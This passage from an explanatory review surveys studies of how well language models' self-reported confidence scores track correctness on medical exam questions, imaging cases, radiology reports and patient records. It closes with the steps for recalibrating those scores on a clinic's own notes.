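Filling in a missing confidence score also has risks. In the MMLU data that Cacioli analysed, the software had entered a confidence of 50 out of 100 whenever it couldn't find one in the reply. This default accounted for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 scores, and he excluded all 980. A clinical system with the same default and a cutoff of 0.7 would have withheld all 980 answers, although 90% of them were correct.

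## How reliable the number is on medical tasks

Most medical studies of self-reported confidence use multiple-choice exam questions, because the questions have agreed answers and a program can mark them. Fewer use scans, radiology reports or patient records, which are closer to what a clinical system would handle. Nearly all the models tested date from 2024 or 2025 and now have successors.

### Exam questions

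*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam in May and June 2024. Each model replied with the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model had assigned to that letter. They left out Claude and Gemini because they did not expose token probabilities.

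The stated scores were nearly always above 80 and came in multiples of five. They did little to rank right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs ranging from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probability did better for all nine models, with an AUROC of 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.87 for GPT-4o. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.58 for stated scores and 0.84 for token probability. Token probability can fail too. On exam questions from mainland China, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

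For GPT-4o, the best cutoff on stated confidence would have stopped 74% of the wrong answers, but also 34% of the right ones. The best cutoff on token probability would have stopped 87% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones. Both results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoffs on the same questions they used to test them.

Token probability also had a lower Brier score than stated confidence for every model. For GPT-4o the difference was tiny, 0.09 against 0.10. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, and writing 0.89 beside every answer would have scored 0.098, so its stated confidence did no better than a constant. The small models did far worse. Phi-3-Mini's stated confidence scored 0.42, and even Gemma 2 9B's token probability scored 0.35. A constant equal to a model's accuracy can never score worse than 0.25. Token probabilities were good for ranking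 answers, but a reviewer could not have read them as the chance that an answer was correct.

Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, found that confidence was equally weak at ranking right answers above wrong ones in a wider set of models. They put 300 board-style questions to 48 models during 2024 and asked for a confidence from 0 to 10. Every model was overconfident on average, and the highest AUROC was 0.626, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most accurate model, o1-preview, got 81.6% right and had the lowest ECE, 0.100. Its Brier score was 0.157, slightly worse than the 0.150 it would have earned by reporting 81.6% confidence on every question. As the questions got harder for human test-takers, the models' accuracy fell but their confidence barely changed. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the models receiving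 only the text of the questions, 138 of which included images.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models of the same generation on 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties, each in its original wording and two paraphrases, for a total of 1,965. The models had to divide 100% among the four answer options. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The largest differences were 5.9 points for Llama 3 70B and 5.4 for GPT-4o, and Qwen2 7B reported higher confidence when it was wrong.

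Omar and colleagues did not report AUROC, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate if the scores follow bell curves. The estimates are 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.57 for Llama 3 70B. Naderi and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.604, 0.600 and 0.572 for the same three models.

However, the two studies found opposite calibration errors in GPT-4o, which got about 74% of the questions right in both. It was underconfident when it had to divide 100% among the options, with an average confidence of 63%, and overconfident when it rated its answer from 0 to 10, with an average equivalent to 88.6%. The prompt may not fully explain the difference, since the questions also differed, but dividing 100% does require a model to consider giving some of it to the other options.

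Newer models are better calibrated on exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a public collection of medical exam questions. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100 in a separate request.

| Model | Correct | ECE |
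|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration. Averaged over the six models, the ECE also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for questions about the skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Part of that difference is noise, because an accuracy of 90% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of three percentage points, and comparing the best and worst of 20 specialties exaggerates the spread. Boie and colleagues suggest that some specialties have more ambiguous answers, though they did not control for difficulty.

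The evaluation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether either model gives lower scores to its wrong answers. ECE doesn't measure this, since GPT-5's overall ECE would have been close to zero if it had given a score of 91 to every answer, right or wrong.

### Images and radiology reports

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) did measure discrimination in those two models. It used 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. The median number of images per case was four, and the median share of the society's subscribers who had chosen the right diagnosis was 59%. Each of four models diagnosed every case 20 times, stating its confidence each time.

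The researchers compared stated confidence with sample agreement and with a hybrid of the two. They calculated the hybrid by multiplying the share of runs that chose each answer by the average confidence in those runs, then kept the highest result. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

| Model and version | Correct, first run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, hybrid | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, hybrid |
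|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 74.5% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.208 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 67.0% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.176 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 48.9% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.340 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 43.6% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.468 | 0.356 |

The stated confidence in the table comes from the first run. It separated right from wrong diagnoses moderately well for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was close to useless for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models. Agreement among Gemini's runs did separate them well. With 94 cases, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, and only Gemini's gap between stated confidence and agreement is large compared with that uncertainty. Even that gap may be partly due to chance, because Gemini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 when averaged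 over the runs that gave its majority answer.

The hybrid had the highest AUROC for three of the four models. Han and colleagues devised it on these same 94 cases, so it still needs testing on new ones. Its ECE is lower partly because it multiplies two numbers below 1. The product is smaller than either number, which reduces the calibration error of any score that starts out too high. The hybrid is also slow. One GPT-5 run took about 71 seconds per case and 20 runs took 29 minutes, though about ten runs gave stable results.

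Both newer models were much worse calibrated here than on exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE rose from 0.060 to 0.340, and GPT-5's from 0.063 to 0.176. The prompts differed, since Han and colleagues asked for the confidence together with the answer, but the main change was that the models were wrong far more often and their confidence scores did not fall to match.

Small models have the same trouble with medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared several ways of prompting models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found none that consistently improved calibration. Confidence estimated from repeated sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence but took more computation. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposed a way to improve the calibration of models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, but on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning,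 their stated confidence still could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Hospital scans can be harder than quiz cases. *CardioLens* (2026) tested 24 models on cardiac MRI from 585 patients at a Beijing hospital, using a subset of 100 patients for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Most models had a diagnostic F1 score below 30%. These results concern accuracy, not confidence, but they show a kind of error that a confidence score could easily fail to reveal. In one run, Gemma 4 31B assigned the most common disease category in the data to 88% of the patients who had it, 88% of those with a different heart disease, and 53% of those with normal hearts. If a model gives the most common diagnosis in every run, its answers will agree with each other, so sample agreement would not reveal the error either.

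Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, looked at written explanations, whereas the tests described so far concern diagnoses and exam answers. They generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 12,000 answers, and its grades matched those of a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200.

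Most of the serious errors came with a confidence of 8 or more: 106 of 113 for GPT-4o mini, all seven for Grok and 16 of 26 for Claude. (The totals add up to 146 errors, but the paper's abstract counts 131.) These shares alone are weak evidence about the score's reliability, because the models gave nearly all their answers an 8 or higher. Stronger evidence is that keeping only the high-confidence answers would not have removed many bad ones. For GPT-4o mini, 16.1% of all answers were inaccurate or incomplete, the same percentage as among answers scored 8 or higher.

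Claude's rare low scores were more informative. The published rates imply that only about 3% or 4% of its answers scored below 8, and these included 10 of its 26 serious errors. Checking only those answers would have taken reviewers little time, but the other 16 serious errors, which scored 8 or higher, would have reached the patient.

### Patient records

Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, to predict acute kidney injury for 300 hospital admissions. The input was a table of laboratory results, diagnoses and other patient data. The researchers varied whether the prompt included four worked examples and whether it included the five features that mattered most to XGBoost, a conventional prediction model trained on the same kind of data.

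| Prompt | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 49.0% | 0.856 |
| With XGBoost's features | 52.0% | 0.856 |
| With worked examples | 68.3% | 0.937 |
| With both | 75.3% | 0.939 |

The model's confidence rose when the prompt contained examples but otherwise hardly changed, so a clinician would have learned almost nothing about a patient from it. When the prompt contained only patient data, the model correctly identified none of the patients with kidney injury, yet its confidence averaged about 86%. With worked examples, its average confidence stayed between 93.4% and 94.3% whether XGBoost found the patients easy or hard to classify.

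*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports much better results from a larger system, tested on the records of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. The system runs on a decision model, which gives a probability for each option it is offered and writes no text. The system chose tests one at a time, read the results and settled on a diagnosis. It then asked the model separately how confident it was in that diagnosis. The answer is a probability read from the model, so it is not self-reported confidence in the strict sense.

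This score, which took one extra question after a single work-up, had an AUROC of 0.831. Bao and colleagues compared it with the agreement among a language-model agent's diagnoses from five complete work-ups of each case. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.827 with GLM-5, 0.830 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.870 with Claude Sonnet 5. None of these differed significantly from 0.831.

The score also fell when the researchers removed or altered evidence. Without the patient's history, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%, and the share of cases with a confidence of at least 0.70 fell from 49.7% to 35.1%. When the decisive test results were replaced with normal ones, accuracy fell to 22.2% and only 4.2% of cases reached 0.70. But misleading evidence could raise the score. In each of the four wrong diagnoses with a score of 0.70 or more, a single imaging report had raised the confidence from below 0.5. One ultrasound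 report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the system gave that diagnosis to a patient whose recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis.

Bao and colleagues did not test calibration, but their counts show that the model's confidence scores understated its accuracy. In the main run, 277 diagnoses scored below 0.70, and 210 of them (76%) were correct. The score identified doubtful cases well, but a clinician who read 0.60 as a 60% chance of being right would have trusted many of those diagnoses too little.

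Extracting facts from text is closer to the smoking-status task. When Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted findings for emergency risk scores, Vera Zúñiga measured an ECE of only 0.014 for its self-reported confidence, before any correction. The low ECE alone does not show that the model reported lower confidence when it was wrong, but the system's requests for confirmation caught some errors, which suggests that the model sometimes did.

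Other extraction results depended heavily on the document. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) found that models were underconfident on drug labels, which follow a standard structure, and overconfident on free-text radiology reports. Only 2.3% of the extractions from the labels were false overall, but three sections of the labels were so unreliable that 41% to 100% of their extractions had to be rejected. Keeping false extractions from the radiology reports below 10% meant rejecting 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's output and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's.

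### Which scores can be repaired

More accurate models tend to have more useful confidence scores. In the licensing-exam study, the AUROC of both stated confidence and token probability rose with accuracy. Among the 12 models that Omar and colleagues tested, the six most accurate were 3.1 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, compared with 0.1 points for the six least accurate. But Gemini 3 Pro on ultrasound and o1-preview on gastroenterology were the most accurate models in their studies, and their confidence scores were not the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Choosing the most accurate model therefore doesn't guarantee the most useful confidence scores.

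The task has a larger effect on calibration than on discrimination, as four studies that included GPT-4o illustrate.

| Task | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC of stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam | 89% | Below 0.10 | 0.70 | Bentegeac and colleagues |
| MedMCQA, 20 specialties | 85.7% | 0.127 | Not reported | Boie and colleagues |
| Gastroenterology questions | 74% | 0.148 | 0.60 | Naderi and colleagues |
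| Ultrasound cases | 43.6% | 0.468 | 0.60 | Han and colleagues |

GPT-4o's confidence was around 0.9 on both the gastroenterology questions and the ultrasound cases, so its calibration error was larger on the ultrasound cases mainly because it got fewer of them right. Its confidence was modestly good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones throughout.

How the score is obtained matters most for ranking. Token probability clearly beat stated confidence on exam questions. Sample agreement beat stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score from the November 2026 system ranked diagnoses better than any first-run stated confidence in the ultrasound study. But that system also used a different kind of model and gathered evidence before answering, so the separate question may explain only part of the difference.

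Poor calibration is easier to fix than scores that don't separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones. On ultrasound, the stated confidence of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar expected calibration errors, 0.176 and 0.208. With enough labelled cases, a designer could replace each of GPT-5's inflated scores with the accuracy observed at that level. The new scores would be lower but would still rank diagnoses about as well as before. The same correction would give nearly every Gemini diagnosis a score of about 0.74, the model's overall accuracy, because its diagnoses were right about equally often at high and low confidence. Gemini's scores would then be calibrated but would not help reviewers find errors.

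Dasula and colleagues found this limit with the kidney-injury predictions. They trained a logistic regression model to estimate whether each of the language model's predictions was right. Its inputs were the stated confidence, XGBoost's confidence, and measures of how far the two models relied on the same patient features. The ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.043, but the AUROC rose only from 0.533 to 0.551. A more flexible model with the same inputs reached an AUROC of 0.710 and an ECE of 0.080. The language model had stated almost the same confidence for every patient, so nearly all of this improvement must have come from the comparison with XGBoost. When a confidence score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the system needs another source of information, such as token probability, repeated runs or a second model.

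### From multiple choice to free-text notes

An exam question normally contains the facts needed to answer it and lists the right answer among its options, whereas a clinical note may omit a needed fact or state it unclearly. Even when the note is clear, a confidence score is harder to produce and check for a free-text answer than for a multiple-choice one.

Token probability is easiest to interpret when the whole answer is one letter. In a sentence, it also reflects the choice of words. A model may assign a high probability to a patient having smoked in the past but divide it between "former smoker" and "ex-smoker", so the answer appears uncertain. Bentegeac and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they combined the probabilities of all the words in each reply. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77, although each reply was only two short sentences in a fixed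 template. They warn that their results may not apply to longer text. Sample agreement has a similar problem, because software must decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Han and colleagues avoided it by excluding the 236 of their 330 quiz cases that had no answer options.

Free-text answers can also be partly right. Over five runs, the system from November 2026 gave 144 wrong answers for patients with an inflamed gallbladder, and 103 of them were gallstones without inflammation. This error has consequences for treatment, but it is much closer to the truth than a diagnosis in another organ. A reviewer who sees a single confidence of 0.7 cannot tell whether the uncertainty is about the gallstones or the inflammation. For this reason, *Just how sure are you?* describes calibration as fundamentally harder for open-ended answers.

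Smoking status lies between the two cases. The answer is one of three fixed values, so a system can read the answer's token probability or count repeated answers almost as easily as on an exam. But the evidence still comes from free text, and Shrestha and Kim found that moving from drug labels to radiology reports turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Exam results can help a designer choose which kind of score to try, but the designer must check answers from the clinic's own notes to learn how often those scored 0.9 are correct.

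## What a low score means when the text itself is ambiguous

A reviewer who knows how often answers scored 0.55 are wrong still doesn't know how to check the next answer with that score, because there are at least four reasons to doubt an extracted fact and each requires a different check.

| Reason for doubt | Example | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The note can be read two ways | "Quit? per wife" | Ask the author what it means |
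| The note lacks the fact | A letter about a knee operation does not mention smoking | Look for the smoking status elsewhere in the record |
| The model may have misread a clear note | "Father smoked, patient never has", and the model returns "current smoker" | Reread the note |
| The note is clear but wrong about the patient | "Never smoked", about a man who smoked until he was 40 | Ask or examine the patient |

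A low score does not show whether the text is ambiguous or the model has misread it. A model may return 0.55 both for "quit? per wife" and for a clear sentence that it has muddled. If the note is clear but wrong, the score may well be high.

Medical records often have wrong or missing entries for smoking. For *Invitation strategies and participation in a community-based lung cancer screening programme* (2023), Goodley, Balata and colleagues sent letters to 35,899 people in Manchester, offering a lung check to anyone who had ever smoked. They compared what callers said with the codes in their medical records. Of the 4,616 callers whose records had only ever listed them as never-smokers, 16% said they had smoked, as did 48% of the 438 callers with no code for smoking status. Another 1,805 had a current never-smoker code but an older code for smoking; 909 of them said they had smoked and 896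 said they had not. People who had smoked had more reason to call, so the percentages are probably too high for patients in general, but even a perfect reading of these records could not have settled who had smoked.

### Misread reports and misleading reports

*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores identify reports the model misread, and whether they also identify reports that later turned out to be wrong about the patient. The study used reports of coronary CT angiography, a scan that shows narrowing in the heart's arteries. Llama 3.3 70B read each report and put the worst narrowing in each of five vessels into one of six categories, from 0% to 100%.

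Outside radiologists had annotated 1,077 of the vessels, from 253 patients. The model matched them on 967 vessels and differed on 110, 103 of them by a single category. Only one radiologist annotated each report, so some of the 110 errors may come from ambiguous sentences that two radiologists would also have graded differently.

Of the ten uncertainty scores the researchers compared, the token margin was the most strongly associated with errors. It is the difference in probability between the model's two most likely tokens at the least certain point of the category it wrote. After adjustment for the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium in the arteries and which vessel it was, each standard deviation of extra uncertainty on the token margin multiplied the odds of an error by 4.15, compared with 1.62 for self-reported confidence. For a vessel with a 10% chance of error, that would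 raise the chance to about 32% and 15% respectively.

| Score | Adjusted odds ratio | AUROC alone | AUROC with severity, calcium and vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty score | – | – | 0.805 |
| Token margin | 4.15 | 0.580 | 0.862 |
| Self-reported confidence | 1.62 | 0.727 | 0.825 |
| Self-reported ambiguity | 1.44 | 0.729 | 0.825 |

Used alone, however, the token margin was a poor guide to errors and self-reported confidence was a fair one. The margin became useful only when combined with the other facts, probably because typical margins differ between severity categories. Self-reported confidence would therefore have worked better in a system that flags vessels by one raw score, and the margin in a system that also uses the category.

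The category alone helped predict whether Llama would match the radiologists. It matched them on 97% of the vessels they had graded 0%, but on only 70% of those they had graded 25–49%.

The scores barely helped predict whether a report was wrong about the patient. For 1,641 vessels, the patient later had invasive angiography within 90 days. This is the reference test for narrowed arteries, in which a doctor passes a catheter to the heart and injects dye. The CT and angiography reports disagreed about whether the vessel had a serious narrowing in 476 cases (29%). Severity, calcium and vessel predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.618, and adding either the token margin or self-reported confidence raised it only to 0.625.

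For 138 vessels, the researchers had both the radiologists' annotations and an angiogram. The CT result disagreed with the angiogram for 42 of them, and the model had read the CT report correctly for 38 of those 42. A reviewer who reread the reports for those 38 would have found nothing wrong. This rate of disagreement does not apply to CT reports in general, because doctors mostly send patients for angiography when they already suspect disease.

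Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues also tried to make the model separate two reasons for doubt. They asked how confident it was that its category was the correct interpretation, and how far the report allowed several reasonable interpretations. Their prompt explained that a report can be ambiguous and still easy to grade under the rules, and told the model to rate the two independently. The ratings still ranked the vessels in almost the same order of doubt, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The model wrote both numbers in one reply, so it may have based the second on the first. The researchers did not test asking for each rating in a separate request.

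### Cases on which people disagree

A simple test for ambiguity is to give the same case to several people and see whether they disagree or feel unsure. If a model's confidence score reflects ambiguity, it should be lower on the cases where they do.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) found little relation between models' confidence and dermatologists' confidence in 318 skin cases that patients had photographed themselves. Three models and three dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The models' average confidence in their first choice was between 4.1 and 4.2, and their ratings varied little from case to case. The correlation with the dermatologists' confidence was 0.05 for GPT-4o mini, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rule that referred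 cases to a doctor when the model's confidence was low would have missed many of the cases that doctors found difficult.

Across all the diagnoses the models suggested, including second and third choices, those with higher confidence ratings more often matched a dermatologist's. But this could mean only that the models ranked their suggestions sensibly within each case, which doesn't help a reviewer decide which cases to check. Dolphin and Knowles left out the companies' top models because of their cost.

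Confidence has followed human disagreement more closely in written work. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared models' confidence on educational answers that human raters scored unanimously with their confidence on answers that split the raters. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.909 for the unanimous cases and 0.833 for the split ones. GPT Nano's fell from 0.824 to 0.769, and Gemini Lite's only from 0.994 to 0.980. A low score can therefore reflect an ambiguous text, at least in some models, but it can also have other causes.

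Ambiguity also affects what counts as an error. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models and three people labelled the same texts. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with the third person was about 0.89 where the other two agreed and 0.66 where they disagreed. A designer who tests a confidence score against one person's labels will count some defensible readings as mistakes, so at least two people should label the test notes.

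Asking one person how sure they are is not a reliable way to tell whether a text is ambiguous. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked annotators to judge whether a statement followed from a text or a picture, and they stayed fairly confident even on items they disagreed on. Each had settled on one reading and may not have noticed the other.

When a question is ambiguous, a confidence score based on agreement between repeated runs can make a good answer look doubtful. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" A model might answer "anagram" in some runs and "dyslexia" in others, and both are acceptable. Across their experiments, uncertainty scores predicted errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones.

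The scores also barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, six scores based on token probabilities or repeated answers had AUROCs of 0.54 or 0.55 on one dataset. Classifiers that used the model's activations reached 0.71 and 0.73. A cutoff that works on clear notes may therefore fail on ambiguous ones.

### Missing facts and conflicting records

In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tried to create doubt in two ways, using 500 MedMCQA exam questions. In one experiment, they added warnings to the prompt, from a mild note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a strong caution that the information might not support a certain diagnosis. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

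| Model | Confidence, original question | Confidence, strongest warning | Confidence, correct answer removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.691 | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.863 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.860 | 0.871 | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.908 | 0.895 | 0.970 | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.987 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 23.8% |

The warnings barely changed the confidence scores. For GPT-5, a lower score wasn't warranted, because the warnings did not change the clinical facts and its accuracy stayed between 82% and 84% throughout. Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret the stable scores as a failure to account for uncertainty, which is too harsh for GPT-5. The results do show that telling a model to be careful won't correct an inflated score, since Mistral was right about half the time and still reported 0.97 under the strongest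 warning.

Removing the answer is a stronger test. GPT-5 rarely chose the "insufficient information" option, but its confidence fell. It picked a wrong option for 80.8% of the questions, and did so with high confidence (about 0.8 or more) for 18.6% of all questions. A cutoff at about 0.8 would have withheld about three-quarters of its wrong answers, compared with less than a third of GPT-4o's. It would also have withheld many correct answers to ordinary questions, where GPT-5's confidence averaged only 0.81.

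However, removing the correct option from an exam question isn't quite like leaving a fact out of a note. The question still describes the patient fully, so "insufficient information" is not strictly true, and a model might reasonably pick the nearest remaining option.

In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 3.5 filled in a heart-procedure registry using real records from 25 patients. They were told to answer when confident and otherwise decline. Across 4,214 responses, the models declined to answer in 1% of cases and were wrong in 9%. Accuracy fell from 96% on questions such as whether a patient had received a drug to 62% on questions about when something happened, yet the models declined only 4.9% of the timing questions.

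Two trained abstractors working separately agreed on about 98% of the answers, so most of the facts were in the records. The difficulty was often conflicting entries. An arrival time, for example, could differ between the ambulance handover, the triage note and the bill. The models often couldn't work out which one to use, although the abstractors could. But the 98% covers many easy questions, and Matheson and colleagues did not measure agreement on the hard ones separately.

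One of the cancer research teams that Sivaraman and colleagues studied also got many conflicting extractions from different notes and found no way to resolve them within the tool. For another team, the notes often didn't state the fact at all, and the team would have needed the scans to find it. A reviewer can't tell from a low score on one extraction that another note contradicts it, so the system has to show the conflicting passages together.

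### Scores that grade the wording

A score may also be low because the writer of the text was unsure. *GeneReL*, the gene-regulation platform, defines confidence in an extracted relationship as "high" if the writer presents it as definitively demonstrated, "medium" if the evidence is indirect and "low" if the writer is speculating. By this standard, 90.2% of its 13,710 relationships are high.

Definite wording did not guarantee a correct extraction. The platform's developers checked 100 of the high-confidence relationships and found that about 90% faithfully reflected the source sentence. In a second sample of 100 relationships missing from an established database, only 69% passed, mostly because more of them failed the check on gene identity.

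A clinical note can clearly state that its author was unsure. Suppose a note reads "possible ex-smoker" and the model returns "former smoker, possible". The model has read the note correctly, so its confidence in the extraction should be high, even though the author's certainty was low. If the prompt is only "How confident are you?", the model's score could refer to either one. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* avoids this confusion by instructing human annotators to mark "low confidence" when the text only weakly supports a label, not when the patient's diagnosis is in doubt.

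A separate field for the author's certainty would distinguish it from the model's confidence. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o labels each finding in an X-ray report "true", "false" or "uncertain", and uses "uncertain" when the report contains words such as "possibly" or "suspected".

Models don't reliably handle words that express uncertainty. In *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B*, GPT-4o graded how certain each finding was. It was right for 91.1% of 980 definite findings but for only 7 of 20 uncertain ones. When three models summarised or revised clinical documents in *Possible or Definite?* (2026), they preserved the original level of uncertainty less than half the time under a basic prompt. They turned about two in five of the statements they kept into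 definite claims. A reviewer who reads only the model's version may never learn that the author had doubts, which is a good reason to show the original words beside it.

### Asking for a reason or for both readings

A system could ask the model why it is unsure instead of asking for a confidence score. Under the approach in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the system would then ask for clarification if the question is ambiguous, and consult an outside source or decline to answer if the model lacks the knowledge.

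This only works if the model correctly identifies why it is uncertain. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models tended to label the question ambiguous and seldom reported that a task was beyond their ability. In a clinic, this would lead reviewers to ask the writers of clear notes for unnecessary clarification. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) required models to label questions that lacked information differently from questions they could not answer. Larger commercial models generally did better, but models using extended reasoning were often worse at identifying the source of their uncertainty. Neither study used patient notes. The near-identical confidence and ambiguity ratings for the coronary reports are another reason not to take a model's explanation at face value.

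Asking for both readings relies less on the model's self-reported confidence. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) describes a method for questions put to a medical database. One such question, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", could refer to age now or age at diagnosis. The system writes out several readings of the question and answers each one several times. It then computes an ambiguity score, which is high if the readings differ in meaning, and an instability score, which is high if answers to the same reading vary.

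To calculate instability, the system starts with a table of similarities between the answers and removes the part that the readings account for:

$$S=W_{RR}-W_{RI}\,(W_{II}+\epsilon I)^{-1}\,W_{IR}$$

*W_RR* holds the similarities between answers, and *W_II* holds the similarities between readings. *W_RI* and *W_IR* record which answer came from which reading, *I* is the identity matrix, and *ε* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The instability score is the entropy of what remains, a measure of how spread out the answers still are.

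When the researchers supplied the readings, the instability score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.762, against 0.600 for a score that ignored where the answers came from. When the system had to generate the readings itself, as it would in use, the instability score lost its advantage. Its AUROC was 0.648, against 0.687 for the other score, a difference small enough to be chance. Both scores were still useful for sorting the 2,180 answers, 95 of which were wrong.

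| Ambiguity | Instability | Error rate | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.5% | Answer automatically |
| High | Low | 3.3% | Ask the user to clarify |
| Low | High | 3.8% | Have a person review the answer |
| High | High | 8.9% | Clarify and review |

The quarter of answers that were high on both contained 48 of the 95 errors, but a reviewer would still have had to check about 11 of these answers for each error found. The two middle groups had almost the same error rate, so a single risk score would not have distinguished them, although they call for different actions.

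For "quit? per wife", the same approach could show the reviewer "former smoker, if the wife reported that he quit" and "unknown, if the doctor meant to ask her". The system could also highlight the word that causes the ambiguity, here "quit?". *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) has annotators of clinical conversations mark the smallest piece of text that creates an ambiguity, but not wording that is merely imprecise. The reviewer would then know what to ask the doctor, which they could not learn from a score of 0.55.

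None of these studies tested whether reviewers catch more errors when shown two readings than when shown a confidence score. Showing two readings also depends on the model finding the second one. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that larger, more capable models produced more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions. A note may have a second reading even if the model lists only one.

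## Correcting the number before anyone sees it

If a model's answers marked 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, a hospital can recalibrate the scores without changing the model, by adding a small program that turns every 0.95 into 0.85 before the reviewer sees it. Recalibration makes the scores match the observed accuracy, but it can't reveal errors that the original scores didn't. To reveal those errors, developers have to train the model to report its confidence differently or replace the score altogether.

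### Fitting and testing a correction

Most of the work is labelling:

1. Run the model on the site's own notes, with the exact prompt the clinic will use, and have clinicians mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Set some of these cases aside for testing. All the notes about one patient should stay on the same side of the split, because near-copies would make the test too easy.
3. Use the remaining cases to fit a mapping from stated confidence to observed accuracy.
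4. Apply the mapping to the cases set aside, and compare calibration before and after.
5. Repeat the process when the model, the prompt or the mix of patients changes.

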